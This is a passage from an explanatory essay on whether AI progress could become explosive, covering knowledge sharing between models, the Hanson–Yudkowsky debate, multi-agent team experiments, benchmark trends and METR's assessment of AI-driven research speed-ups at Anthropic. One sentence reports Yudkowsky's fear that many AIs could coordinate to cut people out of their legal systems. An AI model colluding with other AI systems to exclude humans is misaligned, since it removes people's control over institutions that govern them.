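A limit on the total efficiency gain can turn an apparent explosion into a short burst. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient would cut total computing by just under half, and no further improvement to it could double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training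 than others.

Methods that depend on scale could create a similar ceiling. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a better method helps only if the developer has enough computing power to use it. Automated researchers could then discover many excellent methods quickly, but capability would soon stop rising if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The unused methods would form an overhang, which the developer could exploit as new chips arrived.

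None of the caps on speed guarantees a manageable pace. If AI made all research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, the loop would not qualify as an explosion under any test, but developers would still make a decade of ordinary progress every year.

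## Could AI systems that share knowledge advance suddenly together?

Companies run many different models, each in thousands of copies, and what one system learns can reach the others. The feedback equations omit this by treating AI as one stock of software that improves itself. Sharing knowledge usually only brings weaker systems closer to the best one. A sudden collective advance would require connected systems to do things together that none could do alone.

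### What passes between systems

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so the most complete way to share its knowledge is to copy them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 80 seconds. The recipient then has the result of months of training, but copying doesn't improve the best available model.

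*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It works between models of different designs, and a rival can do it without the teacher's weights. But the student learns only what the outputs reveal. If the teacher picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 17 bits. An answer of 1,000 tokens then carries at most 17,000 bits, compared with the 8 trillion bits in the teacher's weights, so the student needs many answers.

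Developers can also train copies of a model separately and then merge them by averaging their weights. Merging takes almost no computation, but the models' skills can interfere with each other. If training one copy in law raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and training another in medicine lowers it to 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the changes cancel out.

AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, can share memory and tools without changing their models' weights. For example, one agent might work out how to install a tricky program and save the instructions for others. Agents can also divide up a task, in which case they exchange results rather than skills.

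| Method | Main cost | When it raises the best level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Transferring the data | Never by itself |
| Distillation | Generating examples and training on them | When several teachers have different strengths |
| Merging | Interference between skills | When the skills are compatible |
| Shared memory and tools | Finding, reading and checking what others saved | When one agent's discovery removes an obstacle for the rest |
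| Dividing work | Messages, waiting and checking | When the task splits into separate parts |

### Hinton's argument

Identical copies of a model can also share knowledge by averaging the changes to their weights. Thousands of copies can each train on different data, and every copy gains from what all of them saw. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, considers this a basic advantage over people and says it is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He contrasts digital computers with analog ones that rely on the quirks of their own hardware. What an analog computer has learned is lost when its hardware fails, unless another computer learns to imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "slow and painful".

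Running exactly the same computation on different machines takes a lot of power and precisely made chips, according to *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. The lecture notes *Hinton* put human speech at about 100 bits a sentence. On those figures, one exchange between copies carries as much information as 10 billion sentences, which would take a person about 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds without a break.

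The comparison exaggerates how much the copies learn from each other, because an update can't contain more new information than the data behind it. If a copy has just read 4 million tokens, at no more than 17 bits each, its update holds at most 68 million bits of new information. That is about 15,000 times less than a trillion bits, though still equal to 680,000 sentences. The benefit of adding copies also shrinks. When they all study similar material, averaging their updates mainly removes random error, and it takes 100 times as many copies to make that error ten times smaller.

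Developers have trained models this way for years, so the trend in capability already includes the benefit. Hinton's argument explains why AI learns quickly, but it is not by itself a reason to expect a jump.

AI capability could jump if copies of a system pooled what they learned after release, when their weights normally stay fixed. If 100,000 copies each did a day's work and combined their lessons overnight, every copy would gain 400 years of working experience. A problem that turns up once in 10,000 working days, or about once in a human career, would occur ten times a day across the group. The gain on routine work would be much smaller, since the copies would mostly learn the same lesson. Companies already run large numbers of copies, so a reliable way to combine their lessons could suddenly put to use experience that now goes largely unused.

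### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who pulls ahead

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such gains would stay in one place. They argued mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated live in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, self-driven rise in AI capability.

Hanson observed that most innovations are small, come from many teams and spread widely. He expected the software behind human-level AI to follow the same pattern, with no firm very far ahead of the others. AI projects had enormous difficulty using one another's work, and he thought this made sharing valuable, since projects that could exchange what they had learned should outperform isolated ones.

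Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the "local" explosion that Hanson doubts. In this scenario, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in software architecture, which quickly leads to several related innovations. The team's AI soon outperforms the rest of the world combined at key tasks. This would require AI innovations to be far more general, and to arrive in far bigger lumps, than innovations elsewhere.

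Ideas cross borders, which keeps the country that knows most from pulling further ahead every year, even if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. Yudkowsky thought AI would break this pattern. An improvement to one AI's design may not fit a rival's, and its developer has no duty to publish it. In *True Sources of Disagreement* and the exchanges around it, he also objected that economic models treat AIs as cheaper and more numerous people. He thought an AI that could enlarge its own brain and redesign its own software would improve much more steeply than one that could only add workers or run faster. Hanson replied that his models did cover such improvements, as "mind parts" that AIs could buy and sell, and that the dispute was over how easy these parts were to improve.

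In the same exchange, Hanson guessed that the economy would double every week to month once machine intelligence arrived. He thought wide sharing would keep rivals close to each other while all of them sped up, which most people would consider a sudden collective advance. This scenario also worried Yudkowsky, who feared that many AIs could easily coordinate to cut people out of their legal systems.

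How closely sharing keeps rivals to the leader depends on how quickly ideas spread and how fast the leader improves. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a rival six months behind trails by 7 points. If progress became ten times as fast and copying still took six months, the gap would grow to 70 points, or five years of progress at the present rate. To keep the gap at 7 points, ideas would have to spread in about 18 days. Leaks, job changes and published papers spread ideas only as fast as people act. Distillation might be quicker, but rivals can't start until they have access to the leader's model.

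Hanson's view fits the recent past better. Mertens and colleagues found little sign that hidden breakthroughs had put the leading companies ahead, but their data end before AI did much AI research, so the study can't show whether sharing would let others keep up with a much faster leader. Current AI design gives Yudkowsky's view some support, because one company usually trains a whole general-purpose network and a market in mind parts has barely developed.

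### A patchwork of specialists

General ability could also appear first in a network of agents, none of which is general. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this *patchwork AGI* in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). In their example, an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work) needs a report on a company's finances. One agent searches for news and official filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. The orchestrator then combines the results into an analysis that no single agent could have produced.

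Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect networks of specialized AI agents. The best general model costs too much for most jobs, so firms will buy cheaper specialists and look for better ways to connect them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find and use one another's skills. AI groups may also coordinate better than human ones because agents exchange information quickly and a coordinator can deal with every member without layers of managers.

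The transition could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or "rapid and sudden" if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. In that case, the unused combinations of existing skills would be the overhang.

How much a better orchestrator could add depends on how much the agents' skills differ. Suppose office work requires 100 skills, each task needs three of them chosen at random, and the agents in a network have 80 between them.

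| Skills held by each agent | Tasks one agent can do | Tasks the connected network can do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 1% | 51% |
| 75 | 42% | 51% |

A perfect orchestrator would cause a very large jump in what a group of narrow specialists could do, even if no agent improved, but it would add little to a group of generalists with nearly the same skills. Today's leading models are generalists, and copies of one model have identical gaps, so the smaller gain seems more likely today. But agents differ in the tools and private data they can use, so an orchestrator could add more than their skills alone suggest.

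Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that copies of one model are less likely to pursue conflicting goals, but such copies are also poor at catching each other's errors. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. In their account, primate intelligence grew with group size, language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions more capable than anyone in them. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the system's role in the economy. They expect the next intelligence explosion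 to come from billions of people interacting with an even larger number of AI agents, which can split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine their results.

Their main evidence from AI is about what happens inside single models. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like a debate between different perspectives that question and correct one another. Strengthening this conversational style made the models more accurate. Developers hadn't trained the models directly to reason this way, but rewarding correct answers was enough to produce the style.

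This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but it doesn't show that an explosion has to involve many systems. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a single developer could get much of the benefit, as Yudkowsky would expect. The historical examples are also a poor guide to speed, since language and writing took many generations to transform human ability. Evans and colleagues give no rate or date for the next step.

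### Research fields that speed each other up

Fields of research can also share knowledge. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models the economy as an innovation network, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if feedback between sectors and the extra research funded by higher output together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

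A hypothetical example with two sectors, AI software and chips, shows how this works. Each doubling of software quality eventually leads to another 0.7 doublings of software quality, because better AI does more software research. Alone, this effect would produce smaller gains each round until they died out. But in this example, each doubling of software quality also leads to 0.4 doublings of chip performance, and each doubling of chip performance leads to another 0.7 doublings of chip performance and 0.4 doublings of software quality. The table shows the gains, in doublings, that follow one initial doubling of software quality.

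| Round | Gain with software alone | Software gain with both sectors | Chip gain with both sectors | Total with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

The two sectors can sustain an acceleration together, though each falls 0.3 short of the 1 it would need to do so alone. The loop runs away if the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of the two shortfalls, and here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 is greater than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the cross-effects were 0.2 each, their product would be only 0.04 and the gains would die out. Each sector must also help the other. If better software transformed chip design but better chips did nothing for software research, the product of the cross-effects would be zero.

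World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that growth is explosive when every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. Much depends on that condition, because sceptics doubt that automation will advance that fast. As with other finite-time singularities, the six-year figure is better read as a sign of strong acceleration than as a date.

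If each round took two years because engineers had to design chips and build factories, the two-sector example would produce about six doublings in eight years, compared with just under three for software alone. This gain would be useful but hardly sudden. Crossing the threshold also causes no visible step, because a loop in which each round is 1% larger than the last looks much like one in which each round is 1% smaller. The model supports a gradual acceleration shared by many sectors and gives little reason to expect a discontinuity.

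### What happened when researchers built teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether connected agents can outperform single ones. It compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same instructions, tools and total number of working steps as a single agent.

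The teams were organised in four ways. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated until they agreed, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with direct discussion. The table gives average success rates.

| Type of task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
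|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, teamwork lowered performance by 0.3%. The financial tasks were easy to divide, since one agent could study regulation while others read company filings or assessed operations. The Minecraft tasks had to be done step by step. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, which left fewer steps for the crafting itself.

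To match a single agent's performance, independent teams used about 1.6 times as many tokens and hybrid teams about 6.2 times as many. Teams also tended to perform worse than a single agent once that agent could already succeed at about 45% of the tasks. Teamwork therefore has limited value on established work and the most to offer on tasks that are still too hard for one agent, where a jump in capability would matter most.

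Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' work that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch mistakes. However, wasted effort explains the losses better than spreading errors does. The share of tasks that failed rose only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold, and error amplification did not predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

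Even the largest gain in the six tests, from 35% to 63% on financial analysis, was modest as a discontinuity. It corresponds to between 5 and 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, if financial analysis scores rise with capability about as steeply as scores on WeirdML or ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that is roughly 4 to 13 months of progress.

The experiment was limited to teams of at most four agents and models no newer than GPT-5 and its contemporaries, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. Kim and colleagues also fixed the number of steps, so they tested whether dividing a given amount of work among agents helps. A company with spare chips would care more about whether adding both agents and computing power helps.

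*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. It conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so the same budget would run about 1,000 times as many agents after five years. The number of agents would grow smoothly, so any jump in capability would have to come from how their performance changes with group size.

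*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of AI agents built web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew, but only up to around eight agents, and then rose. In larger teams, coordination used more tokens than dividing the work saved.

This may be because the number of pairs of agents that might need to communicate grows much faster than the number of agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs, while 80 form 3,160. An orchestrator reduces the links to one per agent, but has to read everything itself. If 1,000 agents each send it a 1,000-token report, it must read a million tokens every round. Still, the experiment measured token use rather than the quality of the applications, and human organisations of many thousands do function. The optimum of eight probably reflects how people currently organise agents,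 and a better method could raise it.

### How fast the connections form

Pooling is most likely to cause a jump if a single change connects many systems that have complementary skills and whose work divides cleanly. The most plausible changes of this kind are better orchestration and a way to pool experience after release. When systems are already alike, pooling mostly spreads gains that one of them has made, and the team experiments suggest that it also often wastes effort.

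Slow adoption would normally spread the effect over time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that firms had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity and computers, and that measured productivity can fall at first. They add that common standards could make connecting agents almost effortless, in which case the network might grow very quickly.

Gradual progress can become sudden when many firms rely on the same AI supplier. If 1,000 firms improve their agents at different times over two years, their total output rises smoothly. But if they all rent the same model, one update improves every firm's agents on the same day, so total output jumps even though each firm's gain is no larger. A fault in the update would spread just as quickly.

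A collective jump could also be hard to detect, because most benchmarks test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. The most useful comparison is between the best team and the best single agent given the same resources. If teams went from roughly no advantage to a large one across many kinds of work within a few months, that would be strong evidence of a sudden collective advance.

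## Has AI progress already sped up, and how could one tell?

AI progress sped up in 2024 on most of the measures with records long enough to show a change. The evidence that it has kept speeding up since then is much weaker. Forecasters try to distinguish a one-time speedup from continuing acceleration by fitting rival curves to past results and comparing how well each predicts later ones.

Predicting later results is a harder test than fitting past ones, because adding a parameter to a curve never worsens its fit to past data. Suppose the best score on an index, recorded every six months, has been 120, 123, 126, 129, 132, 139 and 146. A single straight line fitted to these scores predicts about 147 for the next one, while a line that steepens after the fifth score predicts 153. A score of 153 would be evidence for a steeper trend, while 147 could mean that the two seven-point gains were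 luck.

### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran this kind of test on four measures. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was an index that combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth came from WeirdML, in which models have five attempts to submit working code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it implies about the rate of progress |
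|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Can change when reasoning models arrive, with or without a jump |
| A line with at most one break | Can change once, at a date chosen from the data |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
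| Exponential | Rises by the same proportion each year |
| Hyperbolic | Reaches infinity on a definite date |

For the ECI, Epoch tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted them to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with all later scores, then repeated this with one more observation added each time. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

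More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One version filled in daily values between record-setting models, which removes the effect of release dates. Epoch also checked whether leaving out a single observation, or a short block of days, changed which curve ranked first. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The pair of separate lines predicted best across these three. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. Progress in 2024 therefore included both a jump and a trend break, a combination AI Impacts also found in many older technologies.

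Epoch couldn't determine the shape of the acceleration, because several curves with a rising rate also predicted well on each individual measure. Progress may have sped up once, or it may still be accelerating. The curve that predicted best also had the benefit of hindsight, because it has a separate line for reasoning models, which nobody could have drawn in June 2024, before any existed.

The word "reasoning" also covers several changes. Within the same few months, developers trained models with much more reinforcement learning and let them use more computation to answer each question, so we can't tell from the timing of the break which change mattered most.

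Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch suggests this is because developers hadn't trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

### Has the pace changed again since 2024?

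METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised tasks of January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the same doubling time from METR's update of November 2026. These figures suggest that time horizons grew at a steady rate during 2026, faster than METR's original estimate.

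Other estimates seem to show continued acceleration. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. However, METR changed its tasks between the last two estimates and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but small shifts in the same direction can change the slope of a trend.

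The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing costs. A developer that raises this share from 1% to 50% multiplies the computing used for reinforcement learning by 50, on top of ordinary growth in computing, but can't do so again. The November figures don't yet show a slowdown.

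The choice of benchmarks can also affect whether a model is ahead of trend. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Anthropic's Claude Mythos on trend on the ECI, but that on Anthropic's own version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. METR has since estimated that progress on Anthropic's version has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

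#### Programming and mathematics

Epoch warns that the three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where models can practise on problems with automatically checked answers. Such practice is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research. The method behind the 2024 acceleration may therefore have improved models less at other kinds of work.

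*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

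These results measure the level of ability, and a model far below human standard at a task can still be improving at it faster than before. METR had earlier found exponential growth in several other fields, starting from different levels, but steady exponential growth isn't evidence that progress accelerated in 2024. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it, so even within software, the benchmarks may exaggerate how useful the work is.

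### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. Such a curve rises ever faster until its inflection point, then slows and levels off. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

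The S-curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted the horizon's logarithm. A 30% error is 36 minutes on a two-hour horizon but just over one minute on a four-minute horizon. Once squared, the first error counts 900 times as much, so the S-curve depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable. They also tested both on the data used to fit them, not on later results.

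Later results contradict the simple S-curve. A curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted inflection point, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it can't rise much above four and a half hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November 2026, according to Faisal, leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

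Ge and colleagues also built a more plausible model, in which the time horizon is the product of a base model's ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. After its inflection point, the reasoning part can at most double. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow almost threefold in the five and a half months from early June to METR's November update, which is hard to reconcile with the fitted date. But the estimates are too noisy to rule out a bend in mid-2026.

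The ECI shows no plateau either, since the record score of November 2026 was above the trend for reasoning models.

The paper's theory holds up better than its dates. Ge and colleagues proved that when several technologies multiply one another's effects and each follows an S-curve, their combined effect grows exponentially at first. The growth rate then falls as one technology after another levels off. On this view, an exponential trend lasts only while researchers keep making breakthroughs, of which reasoning models were the latest. Past growth doesn't guarantee another breakthrough. This view agrees with Epoch's finding that the acceleration came with a new kind of model.

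Ge and colleagues say they aimed only to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to produce a rigorous forecast. METR's objection to S-curves applies to any attempt to date a plateau. Before growth slows, an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### How much can the yardsticks bear?

METR's earlier task suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Cotra counts only 19 that would take a person more than eight hours. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from barely longer than Opus 4.5's to 13 times as long. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but the times people would need to complete them are estimates, and an error in those estimates affects the results for every model that reaches those tasks.

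Human completion times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), two statisticians re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurements of how long people took and used an expert's estimate instead.

Repeated attempts at the same task also add less information than independent attempts would. If an AI's attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. Running an AI more times on each task therefore does little to make up for having too few tasks.

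#### Uneven difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

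The flat stretch could distort claims of acceleration because leading models crossed it in 2023 and 2024, just before and around the trend break. A small gain in ability there can produce a large gain in time horizon. For some models in this range, the corrected horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

But the problem matters less for the trend than for individual models. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to changes in ability than to the exact length of task an AI can handle. Nguyen and Fithian call the match a coincidence that may not hold for other tasks, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

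*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying the estimates of how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is twice too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same.

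METR's chart may understate how fast time horizons have grown because of an untested bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, they would have finished sooner than typical ones, making the longest tasks look too short.

#### A scale without equal steps

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks can rank AI models but can't establish how much better one is than another. The data don't determine which scale is right for measuring capability. If capability were proportional to the time horizon in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about one and a quarter doublings.

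The ECI has the same problem, because the distances between its scores depend on its S-shaped formula. Benchmark designers also choose questions that separate the models of their own time, so a change in how people write benchmarks can look like a change in AI progress. Lewis suggests that the acceleration of 2024 may appear in both the ECI and time horizons because of a shared measurement error.

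That is a good reason not to count the two measures as independent confirmations, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the break. Stretching a scale smoothly can bend a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't produce a sharp turn unless the stretching changes sharply at that point. The turn also coincided with a known change in how developers trained models. WeirdML is the best evidence for Lewis's view, since a general acceleration should have appeared there too, but its early record is short.

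### How early could anyone detect an explosion?

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer with perfect measurements could recognise a software intelligence explosion. They used a random version of the standard feedback equation, in which improvements arrive one at a time and each multiplies software quality by 1 + h. Better software does more research, so each improvement makes the next arrive sooner on average.

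With Chan and colleagues' values for the returns to research, an improvement that raises software quality by a fraction h multiplies the arrival rate of improvements by (1 + h)^0.39. As in the version without randomness, the model reaches infinity if the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1, but it now gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one. If each improvement raises software quality by 10%, the model reaches infinity after 17 months on average, and between 13 and 21 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement doubles software quality, the range widens to between 10 and 32 months.

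Uncertainty about r matters more than this randomness. Li and colleagues also drew r from a range based on a published estimate, using the version of the model without randomness. The chance that r exceeded 1 was 74%. If it did, the median wait was about 17 months, but with a 15% chance of more than five years.

For the detection problem, the observer has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate, which means ordinary exponential growth, or at an increasing one. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of error in either case, the number of improvements needed is approximately

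n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3).

Here z is 1.645, the standard statistical value for a 5% error rate, and ℓ is how much the logarithm of the arrival rate rises with each improvement. For 10% improvements, ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1.1) = 0.0372. The first factor is then 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so n is about 29.

An exact calculation gives 30 improvements. The first takes 19 days on average and later ones come faster, so all 30 take about 11.4 of the 17 months. By then software is about 17 times as good as at the start and improvements are arriving three times as fast. On average, 5.6 months remain.

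The observer needs so many improvements because the first few arrive at almost the same rate with or without an acceleration. The difference grows with every improvement, so the evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements. Twice as many provide about eight times as much evidence. Detecting an acceleration half as strong therefore takes only about 1.6 times as many improvements.

Detection comes much later when progress consists of a few large improvements:

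| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until detection | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

People outside AI companies mostly see finished models. A company's own researchers see the improvements separately, so they could detect an acceleration earlier. Li and colleagues show that merging or blurring records can never speed up detection, although real observers may have other evidence, such as how much work a company hands over to AI.

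The calculation assumes an easier task than a real observer would face. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, all improvements are the same size, and the waiting times between them follow a known probability distribution. The observer also knows the original rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Any acceleration starts with the first observation, and the observer decides only once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. Checking after every improvement would cause more false alarms, and not knowing when the acceleration began would make the problem harder in a way the formula doesn't cover.

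Li and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that not knowing the original rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 59%. With 10% improvements, about 45 would be needed, which would take nearly 14 of the 17 months.

The trend break of 2024 is a real case that gives a rough idea of how long detection takes. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024. Eleven months later, Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were growing perhaps 50% faster than they had historically. Epoch's April 2026 study came 19 months after that model, which is longer than the whole explosion in the example with 10% improvements. The 2024 break should also have been easier to detect than a feedback loop, because the slope at least doubled with the new models instead of rising gradually.

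Waiting wouldn't make the date of an explosion relatively more certain, even for an observer who knew every number in the model, because the uncertainty in months shrinks only in proportion to the time left. Suppose a response takes a year to prepare, each improvement doubles software quality, and the response must be ready in time with 95% probability. According to Li and colleagues, preparation then has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so preparation that began on the first day would already be too late.

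## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and concluded that the company has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and that AI probably accounts for much of the change. This assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check most of it.

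*Labour uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work. AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also depends on computing power.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves.

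The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also draws on unpublished evidence, judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on its team agreed with the central estimate.

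Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analysis choices, such as different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would have gained only about five weeks in a year.

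The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent slope look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

#### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

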